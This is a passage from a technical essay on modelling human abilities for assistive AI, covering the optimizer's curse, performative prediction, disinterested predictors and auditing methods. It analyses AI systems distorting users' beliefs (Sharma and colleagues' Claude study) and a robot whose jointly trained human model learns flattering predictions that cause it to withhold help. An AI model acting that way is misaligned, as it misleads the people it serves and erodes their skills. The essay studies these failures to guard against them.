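In *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling*, Krishnan and Savelka (2026) used students' answers to mathematics questions to identify five types of student. One type, for example, could explain why dividing by a fraction makes a number larger but couldn't do the division. A language model predicted how each type would answer, and a statistical model fitted to known difficulties combined the predictions to estimate how difficult each question was. The method explained 69 percent of the variation in difficulty. An earlier method, which assumed that students differ only in overall ability, explained 53 percent, though on a smaller set of questions.

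This is far better than asking a model how hard a question looks, but it requires thousands of real answers. A home assistant would likewise need to know which skills matter for a task and which of those skills each person has. It could learn each person's skills only by watching or testing them.

### How much people think AI helps them

A developer may be able to avoid these problems for tasks people know well by asking them what they can do. But an objective also requires predictions of what people could do with the AI's help, and people can be badly wrong about that.

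The best-known evidence comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and for nearly all of them a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. Before the study, the programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39 and 38 percent respectively.

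The programmers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. But they were wrong about whether AI would help, so asking users whether the assistant made them faster would have given the wrong answer.

The slowdown was measured with older models, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, among programmers working on large projects they already knew very well. Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from it to other settings or later models.

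METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had also been in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to how long tasks took in either group.

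The comparison became unreliable because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made these problems worse. Some participants also worked on other things while AI agents ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

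METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the estimates, because people expected AI to help most on the missing tasks, but it considers the data very weak evidence of how large the speed-up is. The lesson for auditors is that people's ability to work without an assistant is much easier to measure before they come to rely on one.

In another study, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they create with AI, rather than how much faster they work. The two can differ because people with AI take on different tasks, such as quickly building an interactive display of some data. The survey therefore captures value that timing a fixed list of tasks would miss, but it relies on the kind of self-assessment that was wrong in the first trial.

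### Predicting life satisfaction

An objective that refers to how well people live needs a way to measure it. Surveys usually do this by asking people to rate their satisfaction with their lives. Self-reports are less of a problem here than in the programming trial, because the survey is meant to record the person's own judgement.

In 2025, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues made one of the largest comparisons, testing four language models against the answers of 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models picked up broad patterns, such as the links between life satisfaction and income or health, but were less accurate for countries poorly represented in their training data. In a further experiment, the models relied on superficial similarities in wording to judge unfamiliar factors. Giving them research findings from the underrepresented settings helped a good deal, but a significant gap remained.

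Those errors affect people who have less presence online, often in poorer countries. A system that relied on such predictions would be least reliable where help might matter most. But the lower accuracy doesn't show whether models overestimate or underestimate how happy people in these countries are.

A planning system also has to predict how its actions will change a person's satisfaction, which this kind of comparison between people doesn't test. A model may correctly predict that healthy people tend to be more satisfied and still be wrong about how a particular treatment, or a robot in the kitchen, would affect someone's satisfaction. The comparison mixes the effect of health with the effects of everything else that differs between healthy and sick people.

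Nor would an accurate prediction of satisfaction reveal what someone is able to do, as Sen's example of the cheerful disabled person shows.

### From exam questions to everyday tasks

Capable models mostly overestimate how well people do on exam questions, and they also overestimate how rational people's choices are. The exceptions are weaker models, which fail at questions that students can answer, and simulations that assume people have fewer skills than they have. The programmers' error was also an overestimate, but of how much AI would help them.

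The same bias may not appear in a home. If strong models overrate students because the models can easily answer the questions themselves, that cause may be missing for tasks they have never done. A language model has never turned a stiff key with arthritic fingers. It might overlook the difficulty, or rely on a stereotype of disability and predict that the person can't manage.

Everyday tasks also differ from exam questions in ways that change the success rate. At home, people can try again, ask someone or use a tool, which they can't do in an exam. But many household tasks have several steps, and if the predicted chance of success is slightly too high at each step, the errors add up. Exam data also come from school pupils and trainee clinicians, while the people who most need an assistant may be old, ill or disabled.

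Exam results are still a useful warning, because they show that models can misjudge ability even where the data are unusually good. But designers can't use them to correct predictions for other tasks, because lowering every predicted success rate by the amount that fits an exam could easily make a robot take over tasks that people do well.

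## Errors that the system's own choices select or create

The exams, surveys and experiments described so far tested people whose behaviour didn't depend on the model's predictions. In a home, the robot acts on its predictions. It relies most on the ones that make a plan look good, and its actions can change the people it is predicting. A model of human behaviour can therefore be accurate on past data and much less accurate in use.

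### Picking the plan that looks best

Suppose a robot compares ten plans that would all work equally well, and its prediction for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 bit. The errors average zero, so the robot doesn't tend to overrate any particular plan. But it picks the plan with the highest predicted score, which is the one with the largest error. That error averages about 1.5 bits with ten plans and about 2.5 bits with 100. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

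The effect is weaker when one option is clearly better, because the robot would probably have picked it anyway. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give the average overestimate for three options when the errors have a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.85 if the options are equally good, 0.54 if their true values are 1 apart, and 0.07 if they are 3 apart. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) finds that the overestimate grows with the number of options that are nearly tied.

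If the plans are equally good, picking the most overrated one only makes the robot too optimistic. But if the robot can predict some plans more precisely than others, it can also pick a worse plan. In the keys example, suppose the robot knows its own gripper well and correctly values fetching the keys at 0.85 bits. It can also leave the task to the person in ten slightly different ways, each worth 0.63 bits, but its estimates of these have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. The highest of the ten estimates averages 1.40 bits, and 98 percent of the time at least one is higher than the value of fetching. The robot therefore almost always withholds useful help, even though its human model is unbiased.

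The same thing happens when the robot chooses between people. Suppose 100 people each pick the right key 90 percent of the time. The robot estimates each person's reliability from 20 mornings and stops fetching for anyone it puts above 95 percent. The estimates are right on average across all 100 people, but about 12 people will have picked the right key all 20 times, so the robot predicts that they will always succeed. They go on to succeed 90 percent of the time, whereas they would have succeeded 95 percent of the time if the robot had kept fetching for them.

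The usual checks on a model don't rule this out. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated programs that assign refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They designed the simulation so that no assignment could do better than a random one. When they used a predictive model both to choose the assignments and to estimate the results, as published work had done, the estimated employment gain was about 60 percent. Published estimates for real programs range from 22 to 75 percent.

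Bastani and colleagues also prove that large false gains can appear even if the model is accurate and well calibrated on new data, is trained on data from a randomised experiment, and is flexible enough to represent the truth. Using separate data to choose and evaluate the policy doesn't solve this. A flexible model has to be constrained to avoid overfitting, which biases its estimates where it has few examples. The bias barely shows in the original data, but a new policy can move many people into those cases. They found 55 papers on data-driven decisions in *Management Science*, and all but two relied on this kind of evaluation.

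This doesn't show that the real refugee programs fail. After seeing the criticism, one of the groups behind them found gains using a method that doesn't use a model to fill in missing outcomes.

### Discounting good news and softening the choice

One remedy is to move each estimate towards the typical value for options of its kind, and further when the estimate is noisier. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler and a similar article a year later both used this approach, known as hierarchical Bayesian analysis. Suppose ways of leaving the task to the person are typically worth 0.63 bits, give or take 0.25. The robot should then count only a fifth of any predicted advantage over 0.63. The plan estimated at 1.40 bits drops to 0.78, so the robot fetches the keys.

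The correction makes estimates less accurate for unusual people. If the robot pulls everyone's estimated reliability towards 90 percent, a lucky run of 20 mornings will no longer mislead it, but it will overrate someone who succeeds only half the time. Heitzig and Potham's objective gives the greatest weight to that person's power.

Heitzig and Potham's safeguard is a finite beta_r, which makes the robot choose at random while favouring high scores. The table shows its effect in two situations with ten options. In the first, all ten are equally good, but the robot overrates one by 1.5 bits. In the second, the robot makes no errors and one option is 1 bit better than the rest.

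| beta_r | Average overestimate of the chosen option, in bits | Average loss from missing the better option, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.43 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

The gridworld test uses a value of 5, at which softening barely reduces the overestimate and already has some downside. At a value of 1, softening removes most of the overestimate, but the robot then misses the better option about four times in five.

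Softening reduces the overestimate more when the robot searches through a very large number of plans. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation sigma, integration by parts shows that the average overestimate of the chosen plan is at most 0.69 × beta_r × sigma², however many plans there are. When sigma is 1, this limit is 0.7 bits for a beta_r of 1 and 3.5 bits for a beta_r of 5. A robot that always took the top-scoring plan would need a couple of thousand equally good plans to reach an average overestimate of 3.5 bits, but its overestimate would keep growing as the number of plans increased.

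### When the score shapes the predictions

The errors so far were random, and the robot selected the flattering ones when it made its choice. Training can also produce flattering errors directly, and Heitzig and Potham warn about this "wishful thinking".

Suppose developers train the human model and the robot's policy together, using a single formula that rewards both accurate predictions and a high power score. Training can raise the power score by finding better actions, but also by predicting that people will succeed more often. Suppose the person picks the right key 88 percent of the time, and the formula subtracts the power score in bits from the usual measure of prediction error (the average negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened). The total is then lowest when the model predicts that the person will pick the right key 97 percent of the time, and the robot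 stops fetching the keys. The prediction error rises only from 0.37 to 0.44, which a developer might attribute to a slightly worse model.

Training the human model first and then freezing it, as Heitzig and Potham did in their gridworld, keeps the robot's score from influencing the predictions directly, but the score can still influence them in other ways. If a team trains ten human models and keeps the one whose robot achieves the highest predicted score, it has selected the predictions by their effect on the score, even if it trained each model only for accuracy.

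### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a more thorough separation. Their predictor would learn only to match the probabilities that Bayesian reasoning assigns given a fixed set of data. They call it disinterested because it has no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about. The proposal is theoretical, and parts of the training pipeline are specified only as requirements.

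The data must distinguish observed facts from things people have said. If a programmer said that AI made them faster, that would count only as evidence that they said so, and the predictor would have to judge separately whether it was true. This would be useful for a human model because the programmers in METR's first trial were so wrong about their own speed.

The central requirement, consequence-invariance, is that training must never reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its predictions. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. But developers couldn't keep the version that led to the best results in people's homes, and they could use those results only as data for a later training run.

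Under the formal definition, training is consequence-invariant if it would proceed the same way after swapping future outcomes that were equally likely beforehand, such as heads and tails on a coin toss, and relabelling the predictor's answers to match. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a point that moves left or right along a line, where the published forecast influences the direction. A predictor whose answers are symmetric under the left-right swap can't steer the point towards a chosen spot on the right, because it would have to pull equally hard towards the matching spot on the left. It could still steer the point towards the centre, which the swap doesn't move.

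The safety argument concerns dangerous predictors, meaning those that would raise the chance of some specified harm by more than a set limit, even behind a filter that withholds risky answers. The main theorem is

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors found among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

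Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many mistakes that fit together. They imagine a filter for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If each mistake independently had a 1 percent chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. This is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. They expect C to be small because nothing in training points towards the harm.

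The theorem follows in a few lines from the definitions of C and R, so the argument depends on whether both are small. Nobody can compute either number in practice, and experiments could refute a claim that R is small but not confirm it. The argument also assumes that nobody chose the data to steer the outcome, and that the filter would be good enough if the predictor reasoned perfectly from its data.

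The argument does not cover biased data about people. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data, and their theorem measures danger by what the data imply, which may not be true. Suppose the records come mostly from healthy adults and do not reveal that people with arthritis are missing. Even a perfectly disinterested predictor would then overestimate the abilities of people with arthritis in every home, so its errors would be consistent with one another without any dishonesty. If the data did reveal the gap, the predictor should at least give less confident answers.

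Making the predictor disinterested doesn't remove the optimiser's curse either. A planner that uses the predictor still tends to pick plans whose value is overestimated. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built on the predictor to later work.

### Predictions that come true

Suppose a person who uses their own keys every day gets into the right room 97 percent of the time. The human model predicts 90 percent. The robot succeeds 95 percent of the time, so it takes over, and the person stops practising. Each week, their success rate falls by a tenth of the gap between it and 60 percent, the rate of someone with no practice. After two weeks, their success rate without the robot is 90 percent, and an auditor who tested them then would find the prediction correct. After ten weeks, it is 73 percent, and the takeover looks justified.

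Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a general theory of such loops in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model performatively stable if it is still the best fit to the data after people have responded to its predictions. In the example, 60 percent is a stable point because a robot that predicts it takes over, and the person's success rate settles there. 97 percent is also stable, because a robot that predicts it leaves the person to practise. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable point under certain conditions, one of which is that the predictions affect behaviour weakly enough. That point need not be a good one, and in the example the initial error determines whether the person ends up at 60 or 97 percent.

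Rewarding a model for its accuracy in use could make the problem worse. If people always failed without practice, a predictor could achieve perfect accuracy by predicting that nobody can do anything, because the robot would then take over and people would lose practice. Consequence-invariant training removes the reward for this, but the robot may still cause the same decline, and the next training run would then use data from people who have lost practice. A planner would have reason to avoid causing the decline only if its world model included the loss of practice and its objective gave some weight to times when the robot isn't available.

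### Counterfactual questions and sets of answers

Some researchers have suggested asking a predictor only counterfactual questions, such as how likely an event would be if nobody ever saw the answer. Heitzig and Potham mention this as a possible remedy for their robot. In the keys example, it works if the robot would leave the person alone when it doesn't see an answer, because the counterfactual success rate is then 97 percent. If the robot would fetch the keys to be safe, the person would lose practice, and the answer for a year ahead would be 60 percent.

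Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that if a predictor is asked what would happen if nobody read its answer, the premise becomes false as soon as someone reads it. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes the wrong world. The alternative is to ask what will happen once the answer is known, but this question often has several correct answers. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. A forecast of 0.9 would encourage investors and prove correct, but a forecast of 0.1 would discourage them and also prove correct. By choosing between these forecasts, the predictor therefore influences whether her startup succeeds.

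Bengio and colleagues would let the software around the predictor choose between such answers by an explicit rule that people can audit. Heitzig wants to leave nothing to choose, so the system reports a set of probabilities, C, that satisfies

C = the set of all f(C'), where C' ranges over every part of C, including the empty set

Here f(C') is the probability that results if the reader acts on C', and f of the empty set is the probability if the reader gets no answer. Whichever part of the report the reader acts on, the resulting probability is still in the report. Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists and proposes reporting it.

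Suppose the robot takes over whenever any probability in the report is below 95 percent. If its default when it has no answer is to leave the person alone, the smallest set contains only 97 percent. If its default is to fetch the keys, the set contains only 60 percent. The smallest set therefore depends on the robot's default, much as the counterfactual answer does. Heitzig also offers a variant that must include every answer that would come true if reported alone. In this case, it contains both 60 and 97 percent whatever the default, so a designer would learn from it that the person's ability depends on what the robot does.

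This is more informative than either number alone, but it doesn't show which outcome to aim for. The method also takes f as given. The system needs to know how people respond to every possible report, so an error in the human model would carry over into the set.

### Whether people lose skills when AI helps

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths that could turn into cancer. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to point out such growths. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4 percent in the three months after.

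The loop in the keys example would produce a drop like this, but the study was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial. Critics pointed out that the centres were doing many more examinations by then, so tired or hurried doctors may explain part of the drop. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts.

Randomised trials give firmer evidence about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. All of them then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent, and the others averaged 67 percent. The programmers with the assistant had not been significantly faster.

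The assistant's design seems to matter. In an earlier trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, Turkish high-school students practised mathematics with one of two AI tutors or with none. In a later exam without AI, students who had used an ordinary chatbot did 17 percent worse than those who had no tutor, while students whose tutor gave hints instead of answers did about as well as those who had none. A robot might likewise keep people in practice by labelling the keys instead of fetching them.

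These trials measured how well people learn something new, but a household robot would mostly take over things people already do. Long-term evidence on the effects of that will be hard to collect if people start refusing to work without AI, as many of the programmers in METR's second trial did.

### Influence that users approve of

An assistant can also change people's beliefs and decisions without reducing their skills. Sharma and colleagues distinguish losing a skill from being disempowered, which they define as having false beliefs, or making judgements or taking actions that don't reflect one's own values. By their definition, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost a skill without being disempowered.

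Among 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, 0.076 percent, or about one in 1,300, carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. Severe risks to users' value judgements and actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. The combined rate of moderate and severe risks was about 8 percent for conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1 percent for those about software development.

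Signs of actual harm were less common. Users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 percent of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because the study examined each conversation separately and would have missed regrets that users never mentioned to Claude. The figures also depend on another Claude model's classifications, which were nearly always within one severity level of a human rater's.

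The higher ratings for conversations with moderate or severe risk come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate over about a year. Ratings were also above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs. They were below average where users showed signs of having made judgements or taken actions that weren't their own, often because they had come to regret them.

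Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic trains to predict which replies people prefer. On 360 prompts written to provoke disempowering replies, selecting the replies this model scored highest did not much change the share of disempowering ones. Raw ratings could have a stronger effect. A model of human behaviour trained on them might learn that agreement serves people best, and an assistant that acted on this prediction would collect more of the ratings that seem to confirm it.

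## Testing the predictions against people

Users' ratings and records of ordinary behaviour are poor evidence of what people can do, so an auditor has to give people tasks and see how well they do them.

### Naming the quantity

An assistant compares options, so the auditor should test how much more often people reach their goal under one option than under another. The claim also has to name the people and the setting. "People can find the right key" is too vague to test, but an auditor could test whether people over 70 who live alone find the right key more often if the robot has labelled the keys.

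Suppose that labels raise this group's success rate from 60 to 80 percent. The table compares two human models.

| | Without labels | With labels | Average | Gain from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 80% | 70% | 20 points |
| Model A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Model B | 75% | 95% | 85% | 20 points |

Model A predicts the average exactly, but a robot that relied on it would never use labels. Model B's predictions are all 15 points too high, yet they still lead to the right choice. The auditor should also state the unit, because human power depends on ratios. At zeta 2, the labels are worth 2 × log2(80/60), or 0.83 bits per goal, while Model B predicts 0.68.

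### Assigning goals at random

Someone who never goes to the workshop may be unable to get in or may not want to. An experiment can separate these explanations by assigning the goal. Each morning, one coin flip decides which room the person should try to reach, and another decides whether the keys have labels. The auditor records the model's predictions beforehand and compares them with how often people succeed. Because the goal is random, the success rates don't depend on which room people prefer.

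Such experiments need a lot of people. The standard formula for comparing two success rates, p1 and p2, is

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p1 × (1 − p1) + p2 × (1 − p2)) / (p1 − p2)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of finding a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance (the "power") of detecting a real one. Distinguishing 50 percent from 60 percent requires about 385 people per group, and distinguishing 88 percent from 95 percent, the rates in the keys example, requires about 245. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

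If everyone tries both conditions, the differences between people partly cancel. With a correlation of 0.5 between a person's two results, 193 people would be enough to distinguish 50 percent from 60 percent, instead of 770 split between two groups. But people may do better the second time because of practice, so the auditor should randomise the order. Extra mornings with the same person add less information than the same number with new people.

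In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with AI customer-service agents. Each participant used an agent to complete four shopping tasks, chosen at random from 18. On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60 percent of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39 percent of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 31 percent of the time. Chance may explain some of the second gap, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs of each, and an agent with a true success rate of 20 percent would fail all five about a third of the time.

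The agent succeeded 51 percent of the time with speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 39 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a difference the overall figures did not show. Results with simulated customers were also further from the real results for AAVE speakers, with an average gap of 20 points, compared with 12 for SAE speakers.

An auditor also has to decide what counts as success. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people work through 165 airline and shopping tasks with an AI agent. The agent succeeded 64 percent of the time with people and up to 78 percent with simulated users, according to an automatic check of the final database. But the participants rated 71 percent of the failures as successes, and a third of the successes as failures or only partial successes. The ratings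 differed partly because the check couldn't recognise when the agent had correctly refused a request that broke the company's rules.

Participants may not care about a goal that somebody else chose. Paying for success helps, although a large payment could draw out more effort than people ordinarily make. Excluding participants who don't seem to be trying is risky, because the people who find a task hardest may be the first to give up. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) asked people to invent sequences of coin flips that looked random, and told them they would be paid only if a program couldn't identify the sequences as human-made. The researchers still discarded a quarter of the sequences because they came from people who repeated themselves too often. They then checked that two other exclusion rules gave similar results, which is a good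 precaution for any auditor.

The people who matter most to the objective can be the hardest to recruit. Seshadri and colleagues wanted about 40 people in each group but found only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over. They recruited mainly through an online panel, which would be a poor way to find people who struggle with computers. AI agents can also pass the usual attention checks in online surveys, so an auditor has to confirm that the participants are human. Home visits would help with both problems and let auditors test people with their own doors and keys, but they are slow and expensive.

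Some tests would be unethical. An auditor shouldn't withhold help that people depend on or assign them goals that could injure them, and participants must be free to stop. So the auditor can't use this method to find out how often people would hurt themselves with a bench saw, and has to rely on observation instead. The same is true for propensities, such as how often someone would press a robot's pause button.

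### Scoring the predictions

A human model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, when it predicts an 80 percent chance that people will find the right key, they should find it 80 percent of the time. A robot that has to decide whom to help also needs predictions that distinguish between people. Suppose half the people find the right key 98 percent of the time and the other half 78 percent. A model that predicts 88 percent for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but the robot can't use it to identify who is more likely to need help.

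A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting the true probability. One such rule is the average squared error, which is 0.106 for the model that predicts 88 percent for everyone and 0.096 for a model that predicts each person's actual rate. Counting correct guesses would not distinguish the two models, because both would always predict success and be right 88 percent of the time. The auditor should report proper scores for each option and each group of people, and check calibration most closely near the success rate at which the robot's decision changes.

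Even a good model won't match a particular sample of people exactly. Zhou and colleagues had three separate groups do the same tasks, sorted the tasks by difficulty, and compared success rates at each level. The average gap between groups was 8 points. The gap between simulated and real users was nearly as small when GPT-4o simulated the users, at 10 points, but rose to 17 points with the newer GPT-5.1.

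The test data should differ from the training data in the same ways as the situations the robot will face. If an auditor splits a record of mornings at random, the same people appear in both halves, and the test measures only how well the model predicts people it was trained on. If the robot will enter new households, the auditor needs to test the model on people absent from its training data. If the robot will also encounter new tasks or work in new kinds of home, the auditor has to hold those out of the training data too.

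The people in the final test must also be different from those whose data the developer used to improve the model. Zhou and colleagues recommend this for simulated users, and their own results show why a fresh test is useful. They rewrote a simulated user's instructions to reflect what they had learned about real users, then tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but the gap in success rates grew from 18 points to 29.

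### How good a prediction could be

People don't always give the same answer twice, so auditors often compare a model's accuracy with people's own consistency. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), the dataset behind many digital twins, repeats some of its experiments to measure that consistency. Its twins were 72 percent accurate, or 88 percent of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. That ratio makes the twins look better than they are, because guessing would also score well above zero. If guessing scored 60 percent (an invented figure), the twins would have closed only 54 percent of the gap between guessing and people's own consistency. Peng and colleagues, who later tested twins built from the same data, point out that this first test didn't compare the twins with ones given only demographic facts.

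A person's consistency isn't a strict upper limit on how accurately a model can predict their results. Someone who finds the right key 88 percent of the time gets the same result on two mornings only 79 percent of the time, but a model that always predicts success is right 88 percent of the time.

Fudenberg and colleagues propose a measure that accounts for both guessing and unpredictability. Completeness is the share of the possible improvement over a naive rule that a model achieves:

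completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest possible error)

In one example, 179 students stated the smallest certain payment they would accept in place of each of 50 lotteries. A naive rule that predicted each lottery's average payoff had a squared error of 103.81, and prospect theory had an error of 67.38. A lookup table that predicted the average of other answers to the same lottery had an error of 65.58, which served as an estimate of the lowest possible error. Prospect theory is therefore (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58), or 95 percent complete. Nearly all of its remaining error came from students giving different answers to the same lottery.

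The lookup table makes the same prediction for everyone, so a model can be 95 percent complete on this measure even if it captures no differences between individuals. If the table had a separate row for each person, the lowest possible error and the model's completeness would probably both fall. The table also needs many answers to each question, which an auditor won't have for the layout of one person's kitchen.

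Completeness also varies with the situations in the test. A model of how people play simple games was 68 percent complete on one set of games and 97 percent complete on another, in which one move was clearly better against an opponent playing at random. The best model of how people make up coin flips was only 24 percent complete.

The standard formula scores the best-fitting version of a model. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version that averages over the parameter values a theory allows, so a theory that allows many bad values scores lower. Similarly, an auditor should score the robot's human model with the beta it will actually use, rather than the beta that fits best. A very flexible model may also score well because it could fit almost anything. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a companion measure, restrictiveness, which checks for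 this by testing how well the model can fit artificial data.

### Combining a few people with many predictions

Predictions are much cheaper than experiments. In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, which combines predictions with experimental data without assuming that the predictions are right.

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a city's residents over 70 would find the right key if the keys had labels. The human model makes a prediction for each of 10,000 residents, and these average 80 percent. The auditor then tests 200 other residents, chosen at random. The model's predictions for these 200 average 79 percent, but only 68 percent of them succeed. The predictions are 11 points too high in the tested group, so the auditor takes 11 points off the 80 and gets 69 percent. The formula is

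estimate = (average prediction for untested people) + (average of result minus prediction for tested people)

*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the model's bias cancels because its average predictions for the two groups estimate the same quantity. This holds only if both groups come from the same population, so a correction measured on healthy volunteers wouldn't fix predictions for people with arthritis.

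If the predictions are erratic, the estimate can be less precise than the 200 results alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight, w:

estimate = (average result for tested people) + w × (average prediction for untested people − average prediction for tested people)

A weight of 0 ignores the predictions, and a weight of 1 gives the original formula. The auditor estimates the best weight from the data. In the example, a weight of 0.5 would give 68.5 percent.

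How much the predictions improve the estimate depends on r, the correlation across people between prediction and result. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that with the best weight and unlimited predictions, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 − r². Testing n people then gives the same precision as testing n / (1 − r²) people without predictions.

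| Correlation, r | Each tested person is worth | People needed instead of 385 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.04 | 370 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 289 |
| 0.90 | 5.26 | 74 |

A correlation of 0.20 reduces the number of people the auditor needs to test by only about 4 percent. The number of predictions also matters. At a correlation of 0.90, each tested person counts as 1.7 people instead of 5.3 if the auditor has only as many untested people as tested ones.

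When the auditor compares two options, the correlation has to hold within each option, because a model can predict that labels help without predicting who will succeed. If everyone tries both options, the model has to predict who gains most from the labels. Chen and colleagues note that the correlation for these gains can be very different from the correlations for each option alone.

Luck limits how much even a perfect model can reduce the number of people needed. If people find the right key either 98 or 78 percent of the time, a model that predicted every person's rate exactly would have a correlation of only 0.31 with the results of a single morning, and would reduce the number of people needed by 9 percent. If each result were instead a success rate over 20 mornings, the correlation would be 0.82 and the reduction about two thirds. A low correlation may therefore reflect a noisy outcome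 rather than a bad human model.

### When predictions can replace human measurements

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested how much human data digital twins could save. They call twins statistically substitutable if a study that combines fewer human results with the twins' predictions is still valid and at least as precise as the full human study. They check whether the twins reproduce the average effect and predict which individuals differ from the average, whether the saving is achievable with realistic sample sizes, and whether a correction learned in one population holds in another.

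They reconstructed 12 studies from Twin-2K-500, each comparing two conditions. The table shows four of them, with effects in standard deviations. The correlation is calculated within conditions, so predicting the average effect correctly does not raise it.

| Study | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Correlation | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 0.0% |
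| Anchoring | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 | 0.0% |
| Myside bias | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.170 | 2.9% |
| Proportion dominance | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 | 6.7% |

In the framing study, which tests whether the wording of a choice changes people's answers, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well but gave almost no information about individuals. In the study of proportion dominance, the tendency to be swayed more by percentages than by absolute numbers, the twins' average effect was in the opposite direction to people's, yet this was where they were most informative about individuals. Wang and colleagues conclude that resemblance to people is neither necessary nor sufficient for predictions to reduce the amount of human data needed. Researchers can use human results to correct a wrong average, but the correction doesn't make the predictions more informative about individuals.

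The researchers then considered a study that had fallen 10 percent short of its planned number of participants. The twins could make up the shortfall only if their correlation was at least 0.32. The correlation never reached that level in 500 simulations for each of the 12 studies.

These twins used GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, and much of what the researchers asked had little to do with the personal data behind the twins. In an easier second test, six models, some of them newer, predicted how far Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility, which clearly depends on a person's party. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, at 0.22, and the largest saving for any model was 6.9 percent. GPT-5.4's estimates of the average effects were about twice as close to the human figures as GPT-4.1-mini's, but its average correlation was only slightly higher than the older model's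 0.19. The researchers also applied corrections from this survey to twins of a different group of people, but they couldn't check the results because nobody had asked that group the same questions.

Wang and colleagues still think twins are useful for suggesting hypotheses and trying out questions. An auditor could likewise use a human model to choose which tasks to test, then measure people's success rates on them.

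### Correcting predictions for a new question

Prediction-powered inference needs some human results for the question being studied. *SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to improve twins' predictions for a question that no people have answered yet.

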